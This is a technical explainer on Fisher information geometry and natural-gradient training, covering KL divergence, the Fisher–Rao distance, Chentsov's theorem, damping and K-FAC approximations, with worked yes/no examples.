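# Natural gradients and Fisher information geometry in machine learning and AI alignment

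## Probability distributions and the Fisher metric

Information geometry applies the tools of differential geometry to families of probability distributions. Its basic object is the Fisher metric, a measure of length under which two distributions are farther apart the fewer samples it takes to distinguish them. Statisticians developed the subject in the twentieth century for problems of estimation. Machine learning researchers took it up because a neural network that outputs probabilities defines a family of distributions, with its weights as coordinates. They use the Fisher metric to choose training steps, a method called the natural gradient. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, use the metric and the closely related KL divergence to measure how far a model has moved from a version they trust.

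### Models as families of distributions

A probabilistic model assigns a probability p_θ(x) to each possible outcome x, where θ is a list of adjustable parameters. Each value of θ gives one distribution, p_θ, and together these distributions form a family. A simple example is a single yes/no question, where θ is the probability of "yes" and the family has one distribution for each θ between 0 and 1.

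A language model is a much larger example. Given a context (the text so far), it outputs a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a number called a logit for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A language model with given weights therefore defines one distribution for each context, and changing the weights can change all of them at once.

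A useful measure of distance between models has to compare their distributions directly, because the distance between their weights is a poor guide to how much the distributions differ. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, however large the constant, while a small change to one influential weight may alter the model's answers everywhere.

### The KL divergence

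The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The KL divergence measures the average evidence each observation provides for the true distribution over a rival. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.50 and a rival hypothesis puts it at 0.60. The KL divergence from the truth to the rival is 0.0204 nats, so each answer adds 0.0204, on average, to the log odds in favour of the truth. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 3.0 nats, or roughly 147 answers.

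KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, and KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality. For coins with different probabilities of heads, the divergence is 0.020 nats from 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.023 nats from 0.60 to 0.70, but 0.087 nats from 0.50 to 0.70, about twice the sum of the other two. Between nearby distributions, KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, which the Fisher matrix defines.

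### The score, the Fisher matrix and the quadratic approximation

The score is the gradient of the log-probability of an outcome with respect to the parameters, s(x) = ∇ log p_θ(x). It points in the direction in which a small parameter change would make the outcome x more probable. The Fisher matrix F is the average outer product of the score with itself,

F = E[ s(x) s(x)ᵀ ],

with the outcomes x drawn from the model's own distribution p_θ.

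Now change the parameters from θ to θ + d, where d is small, and ask for KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+d). By definition this is the average, under p_θ, of log p_θ(x) − log p_θ+d(x). A Taylor expansion of the second logarithm gives

log p_θ+d(x) = log p_θ(x) + dᵀs(x) + ½ dᵀH(x) d + terms of third order,

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ(x). The remaining work is to average each term.

The linear term is zero. The score equals ∇p_θ(x) / p_θ(x), so its average under p_θ is Σ ∇p_θ(x), the gradient of the total probability. This gradient is zero because the total is always 1. No small parameter change can improve a model's average log-probability on its own outputs, because the model's own distribution already maximizes that average.

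The second-order term survives. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives H(x) = ∇²p_θ(x) / p_θ(x) − s(x)s(x)ᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, and the second part averages to −F. Putting the pieces together,

KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+d) ≈ ½ dᵀF d,

with an error of third order in d. Both averaging steps rely on outcomes drawn from the model itself; with outcomes from any other source the argument breaks. KL divergence in the opposite direction has the same quadratic term, so the asymmetry disappears for small enough steps.

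The length of the step d is √(dᵀF d), and the Fisher metric is the rule that assigns these lengths at every point of the family. The lengths do not depend on how the family is parameterized, because under a smooth change of coordinates the changes in the entries of d and F cancel.

Jukić and Titov (2026) point out in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* that a network's Fisher matrix F may be singular, meaning that some directions d have length zero. For example, with a single context and token probabilities p, the Fisher matrix with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying it by a vector of equal entries gives zero, as it should, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. F therefore measures length on the distributions and only indirectly on the weights, and a singular F cannot simply be inverted.

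A language model has a separate output distribution for each context, so defining its Fisher matrix requires choosing which contexts to include. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) treats a network as a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, with a fixed input distribution. The KL divergence between two such joint distributions equals the KL divergence between their output distributions, averaged over inputs, and the Fisher matrix is the average of the Fisher matrices for individual inputs. In practice, researchers average over a sample of contexts, so the result depends on the sample. For example, a weight change that affects only answers to medical questions has zero length under a Fisher matrix averaged over contexts that contain no medical questions.

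### A yes/no example

With θ as the probability of "yes", the score is 1/θ for "yes" and −1/(1 − θ) for "no". Averaging the squares gives 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), so the Fisher matrix is the single number

F = 1 / (θ(1 − θ)).

The Fisher information F is 4 at θ = 0.50 and about 101 at θ = 0.01. The same change in probability is therefore much easier to detect when "yes" is rare. Any unbiased estimate of θ from n answers has a variance of at least 1/(nF).

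Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 gives d = 0.10 and a quadratic estimate of ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.020, close to the true KL divergence of 0.0204. Moving from 0.01 to 0.11 gives the same d, but the estimate is ½ × 101 × 0.01 = 0.505, about six times the true value of 0.081.

This happens because F changes along the way. It falls from 101 at the start of the second move to 10 at the end, but the quadratic formula applies the starting value to the whole step. Whether a step counts as small depends on the ratio of the change to the starting probability. For a step from 0.010 to 0.011, the change is a tenth of the starting probability, and the formula overshoots by about 6%. A step to 0.11 is a change of ten times the starting probability, far outside the range where the Taylor series of the logarithm converges.

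The quadratic estimate for a finite step also depends on the choice of coordinates, although the length of an infinitesimal step does not. If we replace θ with the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which is what a network with a single logit would output, F becomes θ(1 − θ). The quadratic estimate for the second move is then 0.031, which is now too small by a factor of more than two.

| | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
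|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, start to end | 0.0204 | 0.081 |
| KL divergence, end to start | 0.0201 | 0.169 |
| Quadratic estimate, probability as coordinate | 0.0200 | 0.505 |
| Quadratic estimate, log-odds as coordinate | 0.0206 | 0.031 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.201 | 0.476 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 0.0203 | 0.113 |

The estimates of the KL divergence agree to within 3% for the first move but range from 0.031 to 0.505 for the second.

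The quadratic approximation is usually accurate for small changes in real language models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to the internal activations of 11 models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi computed the quadratic prediction for each change, with no fitted scale, before measuring the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token distributions. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The test does not cover the large shifts that a long training run can produce.

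### The Fisher–Rao distance and the sphere

The length of a path between two distributions can be found by adding up the lengths of many tiny steps, each measured using the value of F at that point. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For nearby distributions, half its square approximately equals the KL divergence.

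Finding the shortest route is generally hard, and Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023) note in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* that formulas exist for only a few families. One of these is the family of distributions over a finite set of outcomes, where the shortest route is easy to picture.

Ay, van Oostrum and Datar (2025), in *On the Natural Gradient of the Evidence Lower Bound*, write the Fisher metric on such distributions directly in terms of probabilities. If each probability p_i changes by a small amount dp_i, the squared length of the change is Σ dp_i² / p_i. Now give each distribution the coordinates 2√p_i. The squares of these coordinates add up to 4, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2, in the region where all coordinates are positive. When p_i changes by dp_i, the coordinate 2√p_i changes by dp_i/√p_i, whose square is dp_i²/p_i.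 Ordinary length on the sphere is therefore exactly Fisher length, and the shortest route is an arc of a great circle. Its length is the radius times the angle between the two points:

d_FR(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p_i q_i) ).

The sum for the move from 0.50 to 0.60 is √0.30 + √0.20 = 0.9949, and the distance is 0.201. The sum for the move from 0.01 to 0.11 is √0.0011 + √0.8811 = 0.9718, and the distance is 0.476. Miyamoto and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for yes/no trials, 2 |arcsin √θ₁ − arcsin √θ₂|, which gives the same distances.

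With only two outcomes, the sphere reduces to a quarter circle of length π, with "certainly no" at one end and "certainly yes" at the other. Equal steps in probability cover more of the arc near the ends than in the middle. Going from a 1% chance of "yes" to 0% covers a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.200, almost the same as going from 50% to 60%. Distances on the sphere never exceed π, which is the distance between distributions that share no outcome. KL divergence, however, is infinite for the move from 1% to 0%, because a single "yes" would rule out the 0% distribution.

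For a language model, the arccos formula applies to pairs of next-token distributions in a given context. The network may be unable to produce some of the distributions on the great-circle route between them. A route that stays within the family of distributions the network can produce is at least as long, so the formula gives a lower bound on the distance within that family.

### Chentsov's theorem

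Harold Hotelling first proposed using the Fisher matrix as a metric in 1929, and C. R. Rao reached the idea independently in 1945. Nielsen (2018), in *An elementary introduction to information geometry*, observes that these early papers gave no theoretical reason for preferring the Fisher matrix to other positive-definite matrices. Nikolai Chentsov gave such a reason in his work in the 1960s and in a 1972 monograph. Shun-ichi Amari then developed the wider geometry, and in 1985 coined the name "information geometry".

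Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric that every sufficient statistic leaves unchanged. A Riemannian metric is a rule that gives each small displacement a squared length, quadratic in the displacement, and that varies smoothly from point to point. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter. For example, suppose someone asks the same yes/no question ten times, each answer being independently "yes" with probability θ, and records only the number of "yes" answers. Given the count, every order is equally likely whatever θ is, so the order carries no information about θ. The Fisher matrix computed from the count is 10/(θ(1 − θ)), the same as from the full list.

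Ordinary distance between probability vectors fails this test, as a small example shows. Suppose the outcomes are "yes" and "no", and whenever the answer is "no", we flip a fair coin and record "no, heads" or "no, tails". The coin is irrelevant to the problem, but splitting "no" in this way changes the ordinary distance. If a small probability ε moves from "no" to "yes", the ordinary squared length of the shift is 2ε² before the split and 1.5ε² after it. The Fisher squared length, Σ dp²/p, stays the same because the split replaces the "no" term with two terms, each half as large.

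Splitting outcomes in this way comes close to proving the theorem for finite sets:

1. At the uniform distribution over n outcomes, renaming the outcomes loses no information, and the only quadratic rule that survives every renaming is a multiple c_n of ordinary squared length.
2. Splitting every outcome into m equal parts divides ordinary squared length by m, so c_nm must equal m times c_n. Hence c_n is proportional to n.
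3. Any distribution whose probabilities are fractions k_i/N becomes uniform over N outcomes when outcome i splits into k_i equal parts. Working back from that uniform distribution gives Σ dp_i²/p_i, times a constant.
4. Continuity extends the result to all other probabilities.

The argument requires a metric for every finite set of outcomes, since it compares sets of different sizes, and these metrics must be invariant under all sufficient statistics. The probabilities must also be strictly positive, because the formula divides by them. Lê (2013), in *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric*, notes that Chentsov defined the metric only for such distributions. A next-token distribution from a softmax meets this last condition automatically.

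Later mathematicians changed these assumptions. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, describes versions for continuous data and objects that they require a metric on enormous spaces of distributions, which leaves open whether some other metric might be natural on one particular family. Dowty's own version covers exponential families (which include the yes/no model and the normal distributions). It assumes a metric only on one family and its close relatives, such as the distributions of repeated independent samples, and derives uniqueness from the central limit theorem. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves that processing that loses information never increases Fisher lengths, and that on finite outcome sets the Fisher metric is the only one with this property, up to scale.

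Because renaming outcomes loses no information, the invariance premise rules out any metric under which a shift of probability from "yes" to "sure" is smaller than the same shift from "yes" to "no" when all three start out equally likely. A distance that reflects what the tokens mean therefore requires giving up the premise, which matters when the distance is used to draw conclusions about a system's beliefs.

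Chentsov's theorem singles out a way of measuring infinitesimal steps, and one can then add up those steps along the shortest path to get the Fisher–Rao distance. It does not single out KL divergence or any other measure between distributions that lie far apart. Nielsen describes a large class of such measures, the f-divergences, which have the form Σ p f(q/p) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The class includes KL divergence in both directions and the squared Hellinger divergence, which is half the squared straight-line distance between the vectors √p and √q. Every f-divergence is unchanged when data are reduced to a sufficient statistic. If q = p + dp and we expand f around 1, the linear term vanishes because the changes dp sum to zero, leaving ½ f″(1) Σ dp²/p to second order. Every smooth f-divergence with f″(1) > 0 therefore gives the Fisher metric locally, up to scale. These divergences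 differ in other ways only when the distributions are farther apart.

The smoothness condition excludes total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Total variation is an f-divergence and passes the invariance test, yet it assigns 0.10 to both of the yes/no moves above. Its f has a corner at 1, so the squared length of a small step is not a quadratic function of the step, and total variation is not Riemannian.

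The choice among these measures matters in practice when two distributions overlap little. Jukić and Titov train a language model to imitate a "teacher" copy of itself that can see a worked solution, and they note that the spherical geometry does not determine which loss to use. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0001, the token's weight in the gradient is 0.9 under the KL divergence from teacher to student. Under squared Hellinger divergence, the weight is half of √(0.9 × 0.0001), or about 0.005, which is some 190 times smaller. Jukić and Titov chose Hellinger because it gives such tokens less weight.

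## How a natural-gradient step is computed

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on its training data. For a language model, the usual loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. Ordinary gradient descent limits how far the parameters move in each step, while the natural gradient limits how far the model's distributions move, measured by KL divergence.

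### Steepest descent with a KL budget

Write L(θ) for the loss, g for its gradient and d for the step. For a small step the loss changes by about gᵀd, and the KL divergence between the old and new models is about ½ dᵀFd. The best step for a small KL budget ε solves

minimize gᵀd subject to ½ dᵀF d = ε.

The Lagrangian combines the two expressions with a multiplier μ:

gᵀd + μ(½ dᵀF d − ε).

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives g + μFd = 0, and therefore

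d = −(1/μ) F⁻¹g.

Putting this d back into the constraint gives 1/μ = √(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g). The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient, and the multiplier affects only the length of the step. Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*, absorb 1/μ into the step size α, which gives the usual update, θ ← θ − αF⁻¹g. If the constraint used the ordinary squared length dᵀd, the result would be plain gradient descent.

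Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, gives an example in which the plain and natural gradients point in very different directions. The model is two independent normal variables with variance 1 and means 3θ₁ + θ₂/3 and θ₁/3. The true parameters are (0, 0), and training starts from (1, −1). The gradient there is (8.11, 0.89), so a plain step lowers both parameters, although θ₂ needs to go up. The natural gradient is (1, −1), and a single step with α = 1 reaches the true parameters. Plain descent makes slow progress because the model is far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others, with the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F being 9.2 and 0.0013. Sohl-Dickstein shows that natural gradient descent is plain gradient descent in the rescaled coordinates φ = F^½ θ, where the Fisher matrix is the identity.

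### The procedure

One step of training goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of training examples.
2. Run the model on a sample of contexts, draw outcomes from the model's own distribution, and average the outer products of their scores to estimate F. (Using the labels in the data instead gives the empirical Fisher, which is a different matrix.)
3. Add damping, a small multiple λI of the identity.
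4. Solve the linear system (F + λI)v = g for v.
5. Choose a step size α and update θ ← θ − αv.

The fourth step takes the most computation. For n parameters, F has n² entries and inverting it takes on the order of n³ operations. Even for the smallest model in Picozzi's study, with 125 million parameters, F would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradients needs only products of F and a vector, and Martens explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* how to compute these without storing F. For a network, F is the average of JᵀF_zJ over contexts, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters and F_z is the small Fisher matrix with respect to the logits. One forward pass multiplies by J, one backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ, and the multiplication by F_z in between takes little computation. Each solve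 still needs many such products, so large-scale methods use approximations to F that require less computation.

### One model in two parameterizations

This example uses the yes/no model again. The true probability is 0.5, and θ starts at 0.1. The loss is −½ log θ − ½ log(1 − θ), and the step size is 0.5 with no damping.

With the probability θ as the parameter, the gradient is (θ − 0.5)/(θ(1 − θ)) = −4.44 and the Fisher information F is 11.1. Dividing the gradient by F gives a natural gradient of −0.4, so a step with learning rate 0.5 raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30.

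With the log-odds as the parameter, the starting point is −2.197, the gradient is θ − 0.5 = −0.4, and F is 0.09. The natural gradient is −0.4/0.09 = −4.44. The log-odds rise by 2.22 to 0.025, which corresponds to a probability of 0.506.

Plain gradient descent does worse in both parameterizations. In log-odds it moves by only 0.2 and reaches a probability of 0.12. In probability it moves by 2.22 and lands at 2.32, which isn't a valid probability.

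The two natural-gradient results come together when many small steps replace the single large one:

| | Probability as parameter | Log-odds as parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One step of size 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.506 |
| Five steps of size 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.275 |
| Fifty steps of size 0.01 | 0.258 | 0.259 |
| Limit of infinitely small steps | 0.257 | 0.257 |

A short calculation shows why. Suppose θ = ζ(γ) for new parameters γ, and let J now stand for the matrix of derivatives of ζ. In the new parameters the gradient is Jᵀg and the Fisher matrix is JᵀFJ. The natural-gradient step is therefore −J⁻¹F⁻¹g, and multiplying by J to convert it back to θ gives −F⁻¹g, the original step. In the example J is 0.09, and 0.09 × 2.22 is 0.20, the step taken in probability. But this conversion is linear and the true map from log-odds to probability is curved, so the actual change in probability over a log-odds step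 of 2.22 differs from 0.20.

Martens proves more generally that the mismatch after one step is at most the error of the linear approximation to ζ over that step. The mismatch is zero for affine changes of parameters, such as measuring a weight in different units, and for other smooth changes it shrinks with the square of the step size. The proof requires only that F becomes JᵀFJ under the change of parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher also transform this way, but the Hessian (the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss) generally does not. Invariance is therefore a reason to prefer the Fisher matrix to the Hessian, but not to the Gauss–Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher.

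*Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2018) treats the usual update as a crude numerical solution of the continuous path. Song and colleagues note that practitioners usually set the learning rate near 1, where much of the invariance may be lost. One remedy is to move along a geodesic, a shortest path under the Fisher metric, because geodesics don't depend on the parameterization. In the yes/no example, a geodesic step of size 0.5 lands at 0.371 in either parameterization, though it misses the limiting value of 0.257 because the step is still finite. Exact geodesics are too hard to compute for most models, so Song and colleagues add a second-order correction to the usual update. Their faster variant needs only one linear solve per step, and they report quicker optimization in deep network training and reinforcement learning.

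### Amari's result on online learning

The best-known theoretical argument for the natural gradient applies to learning from a stream of examples, each seen once and then discarded. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, Amari (1998) proved that natural-gradient learning with step size 1/t at example t is then asymptotically "Fisher efficient", meaning that its estimates become as accurate as those of the best method that keeps all the data. For large t, the covariance of the estimate is approximately F⁻¹/t, the smallest that any unbiased estimator can have.

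The yes/no model illustrates the theorem. With the probability as parameter, the natural gradient for a single answer x (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") is θ − x. A step size of 1/t turns the update into a running average, so the estimate after t answers is the fraction that were "yes". Its variance is θ(1 − θ)/t, which equals the lower limit, so keeping the old answers would not improve the estimate.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. In *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, an earlier paper with a version of the theorem, Amari assumes that a network of the same form, with fixed weights, generated the examples. This assumption fails for language models trained on real text. Martens adds that the proof assumes convergence to the global optimum, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network, and that it needs F averaged over the whole training distribution, whereas practical methods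 use a batch. The theorem also applies only in the limit of very many examples.

Plain gradient descent can match the result in that limit. Martens shows that, for a quadratic loss, plain descent with a constant step size and parameter averaging over the run reaches the same leading rate. Second-order methods improve a term that depends on the starting point and shrinks as 1/k² after k steps. That term can dominate when training stops early or when large batches keep the gradient noise low, so there is still a case for the natural gradient. But that case depends on escaping a bad start quickly, while Amari's theorem is about the end of training.

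### The natural gradient as a second-order method

The KL derivation assumes tiny steps, so it doesn't explain why the method often works with large ones. It also doesn't explain why a small KL step should make more progress on the loss than an ordinary gradient step of well-chosen length. Martens explains both by treating the method as an approximation to Newton's method.

Newton's method replaces the loss near θ with a quadratic model, L + gᵀd + ½ dᵀBd, where B is the Hessian, and jumps to its minimum at d = −B⁻¹g. For a network with outputs z, the Hessian is the average over examples of two terms:

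JᵀH_zJ + Σ (∂ℓ/∂z_j) ∇²z_j.

J is again the derivative of the outputs, ℓ is the loss on one example, and H_z is the second derivative of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second term comes from the curvature of the network and is zero when the outputs are optimal for every example.

If z are the logits and ℓ is the negative log-probability after a softmax, then H_z is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is also the Fisher matrix with respect to the logits, so the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix are equal. The equality holds because H_z doesn't depend on which token occurred, so averaging over tokens from the data gives the same result as averaging over tokens drawn from the model. Pascanu and Bengio derive the equality for sigmoid and softmax outputs, and Martens extends it to every loss, including squared error, that is the negative log-probability of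 an exponential family with the network's outputs as its natural parameters. The equality can fail if the softmax is treated as part of the network instead of the loss.

In this reading, α = 1 is the natural choice because that step reaches the minimum of the quadratic model. The Gauss–Newton matrix also never has negative curvature, so the model cannot decrease without limit in any direction, as a model built on the Hessian can.

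A quadratic model can still be badly wrong far from its starting point. In the yes/no example with log-odds, F equals the Hessian, so a step with α = 1 is exactly Newton's step. It moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.904 and raises the loss from 1.204 to 1.224. The quadratic model predicted a fall of 0.889, but the loss started only 0.511 above its minimum. With probability as the parameter, a step with α = 1 lands exactly on 0.5. Numerical analysts had long used damping to keep Newton-like methods within the region where the quadratic model is accurate, and Martens recommends it for natural gradients for the same reason. Martens supports this with earlier experiments in which damped steps with α = 1 made much more progress than undamped steps rescaled to the best possible length.

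The second-order account does not explain why the Gauss–Newton matrix works better in practice than the true Hessian for neural networks. Its convergence theory assumes constant curvature, under which the Hessian always does at least as well, and Martens leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

### Why the matrix is nearly singular

An undamped step often cannot be computed because F has no inverse. One cause is too little data. Each context raises the rank of F by at most the number of independent directions in its output distribution, which is 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With a thousand contexts, F therefore has rank at most 50 million, too low to be invertible for a model with 125 million parameters.

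Some parameter changes never affect the network's output, and estimating the Fisher matrix F from more contexts doesn't remove these directions. For example, doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so a small change in that direction has zero Fisher length on any data. Confident predictions also shrink F. In a yes/no model parameterized by its log-odds, F is 0.25 at even odds and 0.001 at a probability of 0.001.

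Sampling errors in the gradient are magnified most along directions with tiny eigenvalues, because the solve divides by the eigenvalues. For example, an error of 0.001 along a direction with eigenvalue 10⁻⁸ becomes a component of 100,000 in the undamped natural gradient. With damping λ = 0.001, the component is about 1. *Projected Sobolev Natural Gradient Descent for Efficient Neural Network Solution* (2025) applies a related metric to a physics equation, and its analysis shows that a minimum level of damping limits the errors of an approximate linear solver in the same way.

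### What damping does

Damping also follows from the Lagrangian derivation. Suppose the step must satisfy the KL budget, with multiplier μ, and a limit on its ordinary length, with multiplier ν. The solution then satisfies (μF + νI)d = −g, so the damping coefficient λ is ν/μ. *Quantum Geometric Tensor Preconditioning for Stable Training of Recurrent Neural Quantum States* (2026) contains this derivation for the quantum counterpart of the Fisher metric.

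The damped solve divides the gradient along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f by f + λ. The step is almost the full natural-gradient step where f is much larger than λ, and almost a plain gradient step of size α/λ where f is much smaller. In Sohl-Dickstein's example, with eigenvalues 9.2 and 0.0013, a step with λ = 0.01 and α = 1 removes 99.9% of the error in the first direction but only 12% in the second, whereas reducing α would have slowed both equally.

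Damping makes the step depend on the parameterization, because λI does not transform as F does. In the yes/no example, λ = 0.1 shortens the step by 1% when the parameter is the probability and by 53% when it is the log-odds. Smaller steps don't help, because the same percentages apply at any step size. Damped steps agree only between parameterizations related by a length-preserving change such as a rotation, so rescaling a single weight makes them differ.

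The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse avoids this problem by inverting F on the directions where it is nonzero and ignoring the rest. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) presents it as the limit of damping as λ goes to zero. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) proves that it moves the model's distribution in the same direction under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, even though the movement of the weights may differ. This result covers only directions, so finite steps still change the distribution differently under different parametrisations. The pseudo-inverse also still divides by tiny nonzero eigenvalues, so it doesn't protect against noise.

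### Choosing the damping and the step length

The Levenberg–Marquardt rule, the standard way to adjust λ, compares the actual change in the loss with the change the quadratic model predicted. It raises λ by a constant factor if a step does much worse than predicted and lowers λ if the step does well. In the α = 1 example above, the loss rose by 0.020 when the model predicted a fall of 0.889, so the rule would raise λ. With damping of 0.1, the same step gives a probability of 0.477 and a loss of 0.694, just above the minimum of 0.693. Martens argues that no fixed λ can suit a whole training run, because the region where the quadratic model is accurate keeps changing.

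*Hamilton-Zero* (2026), a neural network for finding the lowest-energy states of quantum systems, uses a base damping value of 0.001 with a floor of 0.0001, and raises the damping only when the size of the natural gradient indicates that training is diverging. Other common schedules start with strong damping and reduce it as training converges.

Too little damping causes huge updates, jumps in the loss, and a large gap between predicted and actual progress. Too much makes training behave like plain gradient descent with a small step size, which is stable but slow, so the extra computation brings no benefit. Shrestha (2023), in *Natural Gradient Methods*, saw both problems in small networks. Small batches made training less stable, and some runs diverged after apparently converging. With a batch size of 128, an approximate natural-gradient method reached a lower training loss than plain stochastic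 gradient descent in all six regression comparisons, but in only one of three on a classification task. Shrestha used the empirical Fisher, which is estimated from the labels in the data, and this may account for some of the instability.

Even when the direction is well damped, the Lagrangian formula for the step length, √(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g), relies on the quadratic estimate of KL divergence. In the earlier yes/no example, that estimate is 0.222 nats for both steps, but the true divergence is 0.116 nats for the step to 0.30 and 0.378 nats for the step to 0.506.

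Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, construct a far worse case. Their model has four outcomes, one with a starting probability of about one in a billion, and the exact natural gradient is known. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the formula gives a step of about 2,900, but the longest step within the budget is about 6. The formula's step produces a divergence of about 8,600 nats. The rare outcome contributes almost nothing to F at the start, but its weight grows exponentially along the step. A better estimate of F would not help, because models with identical gradients and Fisher matrices can need different step lengths. The number of samples needed to tell such models apart is inversely proportional to the rare outcome's probability.

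Few practical models are this extreme, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they trained the last layer of image and text classifiers. They counted a step as a success if it stayed within the true KL budget and kept most of the available improvement. When they stopped each step where the KL divergence measured on a sample reached the budget, about half of the trials succeeded. With a budget of 0.01 nats, leaving a 10% margin raised the success rate above 93%.

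## Approximating the Fisher matrix for large networks

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Fisher matrix of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 200 exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 11,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Computing the natural gradient of such a model therefore requires replacing F with a smaller approximation, and every such approximation loses information.

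The examples below use a single weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical size for a model of this scale. This matrix has 16.8 million weights, and the part of F for these weights has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 1.1 petabytes.

### The diagonal

The simplest replacement keeps only the diagonal of F. Each diagonal entry is the average squared score for one weight, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse means dividing each component by the matching diagonal entry. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the diagonal takes up 28 gigabytes, the same as the weights.

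A diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix F ignores interactions between weights. Suppose k weights all raise the same logit at the same rate. A natural-gradient step computed with the pseudo-inverse of F divides the required change among them. The diagonal approximation gives each weight the step that would be right if it were the only one, so the logit moves k times as far as it should. A smaller learning rate fixes the overshoot, but it also slows down every weight whose effect doesn't overlap with others.

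### One block per layer

A less drastic approximation keeps all the entries of F that relate weights in the same layer and sets the rest to zero. Each layer's block can then be inverted separately. This is practical for small networks, but the block for the example layer alone still takes 1.1 petabytes to store.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the missing entries measure how similarly the weights of two different layers move the model's outputs. Leaving them out causes the same kind of overshoot as in the diagonal example, but between layers. In a chain of L layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, every weight changes the output at the same rate, so a blockwise step moves the output about L times too far. In small networks, Hong and colleagues found that the coupling between layers grew strongly with depth.

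However, Hong and colleagues review a proof that, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the cross-layer entries at random initialization become negligible relative to the blocks as the number of output classes grows. Language models have tens of thousands of output classes, but they also have dozens of layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, compresses the block for a single layer. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015. Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector a by the weight matrix W, and let e be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output, Wa. By the chain rule, the score for W is the matrix eaᵀ. Written out as one long vector it is the Kronecker product a ⊗ e, which lists every product of an entry of a with an entry of e. The layer's block of F is therefore

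E[(a ⊗ e)(a ⊗ e)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ].

K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[eeᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

A and S each have 4,096 rows and columns, so K-FAC stores two matrices of 16.8 million entries each instead of one with 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the loss gradient arranged in the shape of W, the layer's natural gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹, so computing it requires inverting only two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

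The replacement is exact if a and e are independent, which they generally aren't. Suppose a single weight's input is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise, and e is also 1 on exactly those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The true Fisher entry is 0.01, but K-FAC estimates it as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so its undamped step is 100 times too long. Hong and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of what K-FAC cannot represent, since weights that are rarely active also tend to receive large gradients rarely.

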